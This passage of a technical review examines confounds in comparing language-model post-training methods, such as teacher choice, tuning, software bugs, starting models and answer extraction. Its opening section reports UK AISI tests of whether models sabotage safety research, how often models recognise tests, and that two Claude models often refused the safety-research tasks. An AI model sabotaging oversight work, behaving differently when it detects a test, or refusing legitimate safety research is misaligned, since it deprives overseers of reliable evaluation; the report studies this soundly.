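The UK AI Security Institute uses several measures. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. The model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company, while another model plays the user and generates the results of its tool calls. The researchers measure unprompted awareness by searching the model's reasoning and answers for any mention of testing. They measure prompted awareness in two ways:

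- **Pairwise comparison** shows the model two transcripts and asks which is more likely to come from a test.
- **Post-hoc questioning** asks the model, at the end of a conversation, whether that conversation was a test.

The prompted measures need real conversations for comparison, since a model might call everything a test. The institute used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, a programming assistant, and recreated the staff's tasks in its simulated environment. If a model can tell the recreations from the originals, it can detect a test from the environment alone. If it can't, but still recognises the sabotage scenarios as tests, the likelier cause is the nature of the task. The best model identified the recreated tasks only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use.

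Models can rank differently on test awareness depending on whether they raise the possibility of a test themselves or are asked about it. With reasoning switched on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked to tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, Opus was slightly better, by two to three percentage points in some settings. An evaluator who relied on spontaneous mentions would therefore have underestimated Opus's awareness relative to Sonnet's.

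Counting mentions of testing is complicated because the evaluator model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again in a new branch, often after the tested model refuses or mentions a test. If the tested model mentions a test in only the first of three branches, the rate is 0% for the last branch, 100% for any branch and 33% for the average over branches. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately. Using only the last branch would make a model look less aware of testing whenever the evaluator had retried until the mentions stopped.

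The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in the safety research, and a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. A sabotage rate is easier to interpret alongside the refusal rate and both kinds of awareness, especially if the models compared had different post-training.

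## Differences in data, starting model and software

Researchers can measure two models accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about their training methods if other parts of the pipelines differed. Several published advantages of one method over another shrank or disappeared once researchers removed such a difference.

### Teachers and critics

RLAIF pipelines usually use strong models in two roles. A teacher writes the example answers for SFT, and a critic later picks the better of two answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that popular pipelines used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. If a model improves between SFT and RLAIF in such a pipeline, the improvement may come from the feedback stage itself or from the switch to GPT-4.

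To separate these explanations, they trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For RLAIF, each model first went through SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. On the other 90%, the critic compared the teacher's answer with the SFT model's. They then trained the SFT model on these pairs with DPO. The SFT-only models used all the prompts. Llama 7B was barely better after SFT on every prompt than after SFT on 10% of them, so holding back the rest from SFT made little difference. They measured each model's AlpacaEval win rate over a version of GPT-3, with the critic as judge.

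| Teacher for SFT | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gains of over 10 points, but much less for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4 | None | Equal to or better than the row above for every base model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no gain over SFT on GPT-4's answers |

The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. SFT with a better teacher could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback.

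Two weaknesses in the experiment may partly explain SFT's lead over RLAIF in some comparisons. First, GPT-4 judged models that had imitated GPT-4, and Li and colleagues found in tests of preference leakage that this kind of bias favours SFT more than DPO. Second, Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one learning rate and one β for DPO. But the same DPO settings gave large gains after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and almost none after SFT on GPT-4's, so poor tuning alone does not explain why the gain nearly vanished.

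One possible reason, based on the formula for the RLHF optimum, is that preference training reweights the answers a model already gives, while SFT can teach it new ones. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, and that answer's reward is 1 point higher than every other answer's. At β = 0.2, the optimum multiplies the answer's odds by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability to only 1.5%. SFT on a teacher that gives the answer half the time raises it to 50%. Sharma and colleagues simulated a similar case with 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer ranked around the 80th percentile and the model's own around the 40th, and SFT earned the higher average reward. This can only be part of the explanation, because the preference pairs in the real experiments included the teacher's answers.

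They warn against extending the result to human feedback. People find it harder to write a detailed answer than to judge one, so the answers they prefer may well be better than the ones they would write.

Later experiments support the teacher's importance more clearly than the critic's. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) used three teachers to answer the same prompts, and SFT on the strongest teacher's answers produced the best students. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) varied the critic instead. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy did about equally well with critics built on models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had trained these critics for the labelling task, so the larger ones were not necessarily much more accurate.

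Reinforcement learning can keep its advantage over SFT even when both use the same teacher. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.0 points from SFT on a teacher's solutions to 128 problems. It gained 9.0 and 10.5 points from two kinds of reinforcement learning that used the same solutions as hints and gradually withdrew them. The SFT model trained repeatedly on one solution to each problem, while the reinforcement learning models found their own solutions and learned which were correct. With so few problems, SFT may have had nothing more to learn from the data.

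### Training stages and tuning

Two of DPO's many relatives, ORPO and ASFT, normally train a base model in one stage, with a preference term added to the SFT loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether this design, rather than the preference term itself, explained how these methods compared with DPO. They moved SFT into a stage of its own and gave both preference terms a β:

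ORPO: −log σ( β·o(y_w) − β·o(y_l) )

ASFT: −log σ( β·o(y_w) ) − log σ( −β·o(y_l) )

Here o(y) = log( p/(1 − p) ), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The original methods correspond to β = 1. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback at every stage.

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
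| Original loss, after a separate SFT stage | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Preference term only, after a separate SFT stage | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% after the same SFT stage. A paper that compared it with the original ORPO would have reported DPO ahead by almost nine points, but that entire lead disappears when ORPO gets the same pipeline. With an added SFT stage, both methods did worse until the researchers also dropped the SFT term from the later loss.

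In a second setup, with SFT on the UltraChat dataset, searching for the best β added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. These gains are relative to the same methods at β = 1, also after SFT, so they exclude the additional benefit of the separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues attributed the gains to the SFT stage and β together in the abstract of the 2025 version, but to β alone in the conference version (2026).

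With tuning, most differences between eight such methods were small. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate between 90.2% and 92.6% with seven of them and 87.2% with ASFT. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, methods with pairwise losses still did better than those with pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, such as those of DPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses, such as ASFT's, raise one score and lower the other separately. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0–21.5% and the four pointwise ones 13.5–17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such clear separation on the same data.

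Using the same β for every method would have been unfair in this study, because β multiplies a different quantity in each loss. The best value for the 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.0003 for two of the methods to 1.0 for SimPO, with DPO at 0.003. The ranking of methods also depended on the amount of SFT data. ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO when SFT used 3% of UltraChat, but pairwise methods generally led when it used more than 5%.

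Learning rates can produce the same kind of error in comparisons with SFT. Several 2026 papers reported that on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text, beats SFT on the teacher's text. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) revisited four such comparisons. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each method and kept only the teacher's successful answers for SFT, the reported advantage shrank substantially in all four. In their own experiments on combining several expert models into one, changing the learning rate alone moved the SFT score by up to 11.3 points. The best rates for SFT were about five times those for on-policy distillation, so a shared rate would have put at least one of the two methods at a disadvantage.

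After this tuning, SFT and on-policy distillation were nearly level on the tasks the teachers had trained for. Xie and colleagues describe performance on other tasks as similar too, but on-policy distillation did better in their Qwen3-8B results. In one setting SFT lost 3.0 points and distillation lost 0.8, and in the other SFT lost 2.0 and distillation gained 0.6. These gaps are smaller than the advantage that fair tuning removed, but well beyond the variation between random seeds. They fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting.

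### Software bugs

A bug in shared software can lower one method's scores in many comparisons. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs that had lowered published SFT scores. The affected papers compared SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with the mixed-policy methods they proposed, which combine imitation of expert solutions with reinforcement learning.

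The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A full batch rarely fits in memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. To save memory on the graphics chips, developers can run the update on the computer's main processor. When they did, DeepSpeed used only the first micro-batch's gradient. With four micro-batches per update, three quarters of the data would have had no effect. The bug dates from September 2024 and affected several popular training programs, including OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory.

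The other bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. Suppose one small batch contains 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another contains 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average over all the tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF averaged the two batch averages instead, which gives 1.5 and makes each token in the first batch count nine times as much as a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each combination of fixes and averaged the scores over six benchmarks:

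| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8 |

The close match with verl is good evidence that the corrected score is right. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the baselines' scores.

With working software, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of five mixed-policy methods. SRFT's own baseline had a different problem, which was that its learning rate was ten times lower than in the other papers. Limozin and colleagues averaged 48.3 with SRFT's settings for SFT and 53.8 with the usual ones, which cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT still did better on three tests outside mathematics,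 scoring 62.5 against 59.9.

The standard pipeline had an SFT stage and 500 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas the mixed-policy methods had 500 steps in total. A shortened version with 50 steps is therefore the fairer comparison. It scored 55.6 with a little over half the computation of LUFFY, one of the five methods. Mixed-policy training could still help after a sound SFT stage, but neither Limozin and colleagues nor the original papers tested this. Limozin and colleagues also could not confirm the SFT setup behind two of the five methods.

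### The starting model

In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, the standard pipeline's lead over the best mixed-policy method depended heavily on the starting model. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was 22.2 points, compared with only 3.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama's pretraining included much less mathematics, so before SFT the model rarely produced correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward. Prompts may explain part of the larger gap, because three of the five Llama scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt template.

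A starting model can also make a poor training signal look useful. Researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved reasoning even with random rewards, a single training problem or only wrong answers to learn from. Most of this evidence came from Qwen models and mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, later presented at ICLR 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with mathematics and logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training with different rewards. Operation is one category of puzzles in the KOR-Bench benchmark, and SynLogic is a separate collection.

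| Test and model | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| MATH500, Llama | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Operation, Qwen | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Operation, Llama | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| SynLogic, Qwen | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| SynLogic, Llama | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every row. Random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen and hurt Llama on mathematics, but improved both models on Operation. Wu and colleagues explain this by what they call model-task alignment, measured by pass@k before training. If a model can already solve a kind of problem within several attempts, almost any training may bring out the ability, but otherwise the reward has to be informative.

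The other two surprising results followed the same pattern. Qwen scored 65.2% on MATH500 after training on one selected problem, not far below the 71.0% from the full dataset, but training on one selected puzzle left it at 0.8% on SynLogic. Learning only from wrong answers gave 68.7% on MATH500 but no improvement on SynLogic, where learning only from correct answers gave 24.8%.

Alternatively, Qwen may have seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a question, it completed the rest word for word for 21% of MATH500. It never did so for Operation, but random rewards helped there too. Contamination may therefore explain some of the effect in mathematics, but the effect can also occur without it.

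Alignment is not a perfect predictor either. Wu and colleagues class both models as strong on another KOR-Bench category, Counterfactual, yet incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score there from 17.2% to 12.8% and Llama's from 86.4% to 83.2%. Single-attempt accuracy would have been a worse predictor. Qwen started at 45.2% on the reasoning collection BBH, above its 27.2% on Operation, but random rewards reduced its BBH score to 32.7%. The study covers only two models, one a base model and the other already instruction-tuned.

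A run with random rewards is thus a useful control for any claim about a reward, because without it a researcher might credit the reward with the whole gain. On MATH500, correct rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 30.2 points and random ones raised it by 16.7, so only 13.5 points of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

The starting model can also affect results more than the preference data does. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs built from its own answers and, separately, on pairs built from Llama 7B's, and got win rates of 71.1% and 68.5%. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Changing the base model moved the win rate by 23.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for changing the pairs.

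### Scores measured between stages

Many developers choose an SFT model by its benchmark score and then apply reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) tested whether the best model after SFT is also the best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models on different amounts and selections of SFT data, trained them further with GRPO, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

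One cause was repeating the same SFT data. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving through four passes, but its final score levelled off after two. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score considerably, but the more SFT it received, the lower it scored after reinforcement learning. Another cause was the choice of examples. Training on short solutions raised the score after SFT faster than training on a random selection, but led to a clearly lower final score.

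The two hypothetical models from the discussion of pass@k show how this can happen. Model B had the higher single-attempt score but never solved half the problems, while Model A solved every problem some of the time. GRPO can learn from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds, so Model A could in principle reach 100%, but Model B cannot rise above 50% unless skills carry over from one problem to another. Repeated SFT on the same solutions can narrow a model's answers in this way. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes newer SFT losses that keep alternative tokens probable so that reinforcement learning has alternatives to explore.

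Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 after SFT predicted the final score better than single-attempt accuracy did. When they varied the SFT dataset, the rank correlation between pass@64 and the final score was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for single-attempt accuracy. Loss on held-out solutions was also a good predictor when the dataset stayed the same, because it rose with overfitting that did not show up in accuracy. It cannot rank models trained on different datasets, because it also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the held-out text. These tests exclude Qwen3, whose final scores were too similar to rank.

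Better SFT often leads to a better model after reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues' corrected SFT model had a higher reward than the faulty one both at the start of reinforcement learning and at the end. But a change that raises the score after SFT by making the model's answers more uniform can make the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. A paper that proposes a new SFT method for reasoning models and reports results only after SFT may therefore recommend the worse starting point.

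### Controls and what they cost

Every method in a comparison should start from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and get the same outside help. If GPT-4 labels pairs for DPO, the comparison should include an SFT model trained on GPT-4's answers. Each method needs its own search over learning rate and β, scored on problems that are not in the final test, and several runs with different seeds. Rerunning the baseline in a second training program can reveal a bug that makes a method look weak. The task should be difficult for at least one starting model. If a later stage will follow in practice, the evaluation should come after it.

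Some inputs cannot be equal because the methods need different kinds of data. For 10,000 prompts, SFT needs 10,000 good answers, DPO needs 20,000 answers and 10,000 judgments, and RLVR needs a way to check answers but no examples. A comparison can therefore match the prompts or the cost of the data, but not both. The relative cost also depends on whether people or models supply the data. Sharma and colleagues note that a person can usually compare two answers more easily than write one, but a model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both.

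Matching computation has a similar drawback. On-policy distillation took 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours as SFT in Xie and colleagues' two settings. An SFT run could use the same amount of computation by repeating its data, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this could do harm. Adding new examples would be more sensible, but the two methods would then use different data. Plotting each method's score against computation avoids having to choose a single amount, but requires more runs.

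Tuning effort is the hardest to equalise. Suppose an SFT run takes one GPU-hour and an on-policy run takes 20. If each method gets 300 GPU-hours, SFT can try 300 settings and the on-policy method only 15, which favours SFT. Allowing 15 settings each is fairer to the on-policy method but gives it 20 times the computation. Either rule is defensible if the paper states it, and a result that holds under both is much stronger. Few groups have enough computing power to test both. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight methods took about 651 GPU-days, and Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours, or over 40,000 GPU-days, to study one sequence of two stages.

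## Accuracy scores that depend on prompt and answer format

Bugs in training software have made SFT look weak in several papers, and the software that marks a test can distort a comparison too. An accuracy score based on written answers takes four steps:

1. The evaluator puts each question into a prompt template, which may add instructions, worked examples or chat markers.
2. The model writes a response under chosen settings, such as a temperature and a token limit.
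3. A program extracts the final answer from the response.
4. The program compares that answer with the correct one.

Rules for extracting the answer from a response vary. A strict rule might accept only a number that follows "The answer is", while a flexible rule might take the last number in the response.

| End of the response | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is 42. | Right | Right |
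| So she has 42 apples. | Wrong | Right |
| The answer is 42. That is 8 more than Tom has. | Right | Wrong |

The strict score is f × a, where f is the share of responses that follow the required format and a is the share of those that are correct. A model with f = 60% and a = 70% scores 42%. Training that raises f to 95% lifts the score to 66.5%, even if the model gets no better at mathematics.

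Training methods teach format in different ways. SFT trains the model to copy the format of its examples. Lambert describes two popular mathematics datasets: one puts the answer in a LaTeX box, and the other puts it after "The answer is:". Training on both can give worse results than training on one. RLVR uses an extraction rule to compute its reward, so it directly trains the model to satisfy that rule, and scores on a test that uses the same rule will reflect that training. DPO teaches a format mainly when the preferred and rejected answers differ in format.

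A strict score is right for a buyer whose software will read the answers in that format, but it is riskier as evidence that one training method teaches a model more mathematics than another.

### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. The test prompts stated the new rules. Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

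The researchers started from one SFT checkpoint and trained it further with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. The navigation figures are for single moves, not completed routes.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
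| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL and SFT also differed when the rules stayed the same and the pictures changed. Accuracy on red cards started at 23.6%. Training on black cards raised it to 41.2% with RL and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT.

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model, without SFT, every run failed because the reward program could not extract anything from the model's rambling responses. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. Its gains in the card game depended partly on a checking program that reported the model's errors and let it try again. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

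The SFT model's 1.3% is suspiciously low. Choosing at random among a few permitted moves would score far higher, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. The starting checkpoint had also been through SFT and scored 80.8%, which suggests continuing SFT on the same instructions caused the drop.

### Training on a frozen prompt

Later in 2025, Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced SFT's collapse and looked for its cause (*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*). They trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", but were tested with prompts that required numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead.

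Their first test distinguished following the instructions from solving the puzzle. They counted a response as valid if it used the permitted symbols, or the stated card values in a legal formula, even if the answer was wrong. The share of valid responses was high early in SFT, then dropped quickly along with accuracy.

A further test used "fake" environments, in which the prompt gave the new instructions but the program marked answers by the old ones. On Sokoban, the SFT version of Qwen scored 0% when marked by the new instructions and 93% when marked by the old. Llama scored 0% and 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but followed the old instructions when answering. Qwen was an exception on the card game, where it scored 1% in the fake environment and about 24% on two of the new card rules.

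Lin and colleagues attribute this to a frozen prompt. If every training example contains the same instructions, a model that ignores them can reach the same SFT loss as one that uses them. To address this, they replaced the four action names in each example with random words and defined those words in the prompt. As a second remedy, they added written reasoning to the example answers. The table shows the results for Qwen on Sokoban.

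| Training | Original task | Numbers as actions | Arbitrary symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT with varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Short SFT, then GRPO | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

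Varied prompts fixed the response to new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples of reasoning.

The frozen prompt does not explain every failure. On the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested, with face cards worth 11 to 13, Qwen scored 6% after ordinary SFT and only 7% with varied prompts. Training had included no numbers above 10, so the model lacked practice with both the arithmetic and the instruction. Adding reasoning to the varied prompts raised the score to 89%, compared with 80% for RL.

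The comparison with RL has several weaknesses. Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest average score on the test conditions themselves. Their RL version of Llama reached only 43% on the original Sokoban task, so that run had largely failed to learn. Their main results include no RL run with varied prompts. The example reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with RL, so the best SFT models also depended on RL.

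### The source and amount of SFT data

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the same claim for mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language knowledge. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%.

They compared SFT solutions from two sources, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the GRPO-trained model itself, and varied the number of solutions. GRPO learns from eight attempts per problem, while the usual SFT dataset has one correct solution for each. The larger SFT dataset matched GRPO's total, with about 40,000 correct solutions and 99,000 incorrect ones.

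| Source of SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | Number of attempts matched to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7% | 44.4% |

Repeating a smaller dataset until training used the same amount of computation worked less well, so the number of different solutions mattered. The evidence supports a tie between the best mixture and RL, because the mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of the evaluation error and each figure comes from one training run. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL 42.5%. Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL.

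Answer format probably inflates the gap between RL and SFT on the smaller datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. Lack of knowledge alone would not produce scores this low, so the evaluation software was probably failing to find the model's answers. These two tests account for about 70% of the SFT model's total deficit to RL. Without them, the average gap falls from 8.8 points to 3.0, with the RL model at 44.7% and the SFT model at 41.7% on the other ten tests. The gain from RL may be inflated too, since the model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before RL and 45.7% after.

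Hou and colleagues also suggest that more data helps because larger datasets include more of the rarely used solution methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, and SFT models trained on larger datasets used the rare ones more often and more successfully. When the researchers removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro responses using those methods fell from 108 to 40. But they measured these effects on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, where better formatting would also turn wrong responses into right ones.

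Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer. Each question has K correct answers, which stand for different methods, and each answer has its own cue in the prompt. In the SFT data, one method is common and the others are rare. SFT and RL both do well on ordinary prompts, which contain many cues. On new prompts with a single cue, RL's error shrinks as 1/K³ because it has learned all the answers equally. SFT does as well on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers, but is right at most half the time on those that make up 1/K or less. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

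The shares must add up to 100%, so at most four of the 100 methods could reach the higher threshold. The theorem's guarantee that SFT matches RL therefore covers only a few common methods. A larger dataset from the same source contains more examples of a rare method, but the method's share of the data stays the same on average, so the theorem supports the experiments only loosely.

The observation behind the original claim still holds. Long SFT on narrow data with fixed instructions can make a model ignore new ones, and RL from a moderate SFT checkpoint is less prone to this. But "memorises" is a poor description of a model that still solves 93% of puzzles in its old vocabulary. Changing the data removed the failure, so it is not inherent in the SFT loss. RL still has a practical advantage, because it generalised without specially designed examples, and in both later papers the best SFT data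 came from models that had already been trained with RL.

### One comparison at four model sizes

Format can also change the ranking of methods in a controlled comparison. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the runs used the same software and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. SFT trained on the dataset's solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of answers the models had generated.

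SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token as its reward and has no reference model, came last among the five offline methods at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. Li calls this a complete inversion and attributes it to model size. The table gives accuracy for the original runs, first with strict matching and then with flexible extraction.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
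|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% / not given | 10.7% / 62.9% | 75.8% / not given |
| SFT | 54.7% / 55.6% | 18.0% / 44.3% | 76.4% / 80.3% |
| DPO | 51.2% / 49.8% | 16.5% / 42.9% | 83.9% / 85.0% |
| Identity preference optimization | 52.4% / 52.3% | not given | 81.4% / 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% / 51.2% | not given | 80.2% / 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.4% / 43.1% | 6.9% / 40.6% | 85.8% / 81.0% |

With flexible extraction, SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the inversion and describes SimPO's answers as exceptionally well formatted. But a flexible rule should also find a well-formatted answer. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible score, so in at least 64 of the 1,319 problems, the flexible rule must have picked a wrong number where the strict rule found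 the right one. The model may have kept writing after its answer, as in the example with Tom.

The flexible score may therefore understate SimPO's accuracy. Using the higher of each model's two scores, SimPO gets 85.8%, DPO 85.0% and SFT 80.3%. SimPO's first place thus depends on the extraction rule, and its lead over DPO is small at best. SFT falls from first at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion under either rule, so format does not explain the whole reversal.

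Model size remains a possible explanation, but so do the training settings. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7 billion parameters. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion, but nobody trained the 7-billion-parameter model without it. Every method also used the same learning rate, and SFT barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's score, which could mean that SFT needed a higher rate. SimPO's β was 0.1, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found 1.0 best for their 8-billion-parameter model.

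The two rules give very different results for the 3-billion-parameter models. SFT raised the starting model's score by about seven points under strict matching but lowered it by 19 points under flexible extraction, where DPO and SimPO lowered it even more. Someone would have to read the responses to know which rule is more accurate. Li also attributes a 67.9-point gain for DPO between 3 and 7 billion parameters to model size, but the gain is about 42 points with flexible extraction.

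The ranking did not carry over to other tests either. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, counting an online RL method that scored 58.0%. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the gap was only 0.54 points, which sampling error alone could produce.

### Under-reported baselines

If the starting model often breaks the required format, almost any training that teaches the format will appear to improve reasoning. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. They compared the papers' scores for the starting models with Qwen's official figures and with a standardised evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported baselines that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below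 the properly measured starting model.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards and 28.8 points from correct ones. The model's reported starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From that higher baseline, the gains would be about 6 and 14 points.

This correction has its own weakness, because it compares a starting model measured in one setup with a trained model measured in another, and a better setup might raise the trained model's score as well. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because the trained models had not been released. Their findings show that the reported gains are unreliable but do not show that the true gains are zero. The researchers also argue that if a better prompt or sampling setting can produce the same improvement, the training may have taught the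 model to fit the test format rather than to reason.

Studies already discussed in this report differ just as much. Four of them measured the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH500 before and after RL with correct rewards:

| Study | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, GRPO | 34.5% | 76.3% | 41.8 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0% | 30.2 points |
| Hou and colleagues | 63.6% | 74.8% | 11.2 points |
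| Hochlehnert and colleagues, testing SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.6% | 77.9% | 13.3 points |

The scores differ by 30 points before training but by no more than seven afterward. The training runs and sampling settings were different, but most of the disagreement about how much RL helps comes from the different baseline scores. Training with random rewards raised Wu and colleagues' score to 57.5%, which is below the two higher baselines. Some of the apparent benefit of random rewards on this test may therefore come from better formatting.

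### Seeds, decoding and small tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a score can change when the model stays the same. They tested nine reasoning models on MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and AMC has 40, so each is worth 2.5.

AIME scores varied by up to 15 points across 20 random seeds, which determine the tokens a model samples. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ten runs averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two single runs of that model would differ by seven points or more about 30% of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, but it does not make the test's 30 problems more representative of mathematics.

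Other choices had effects of similar size:

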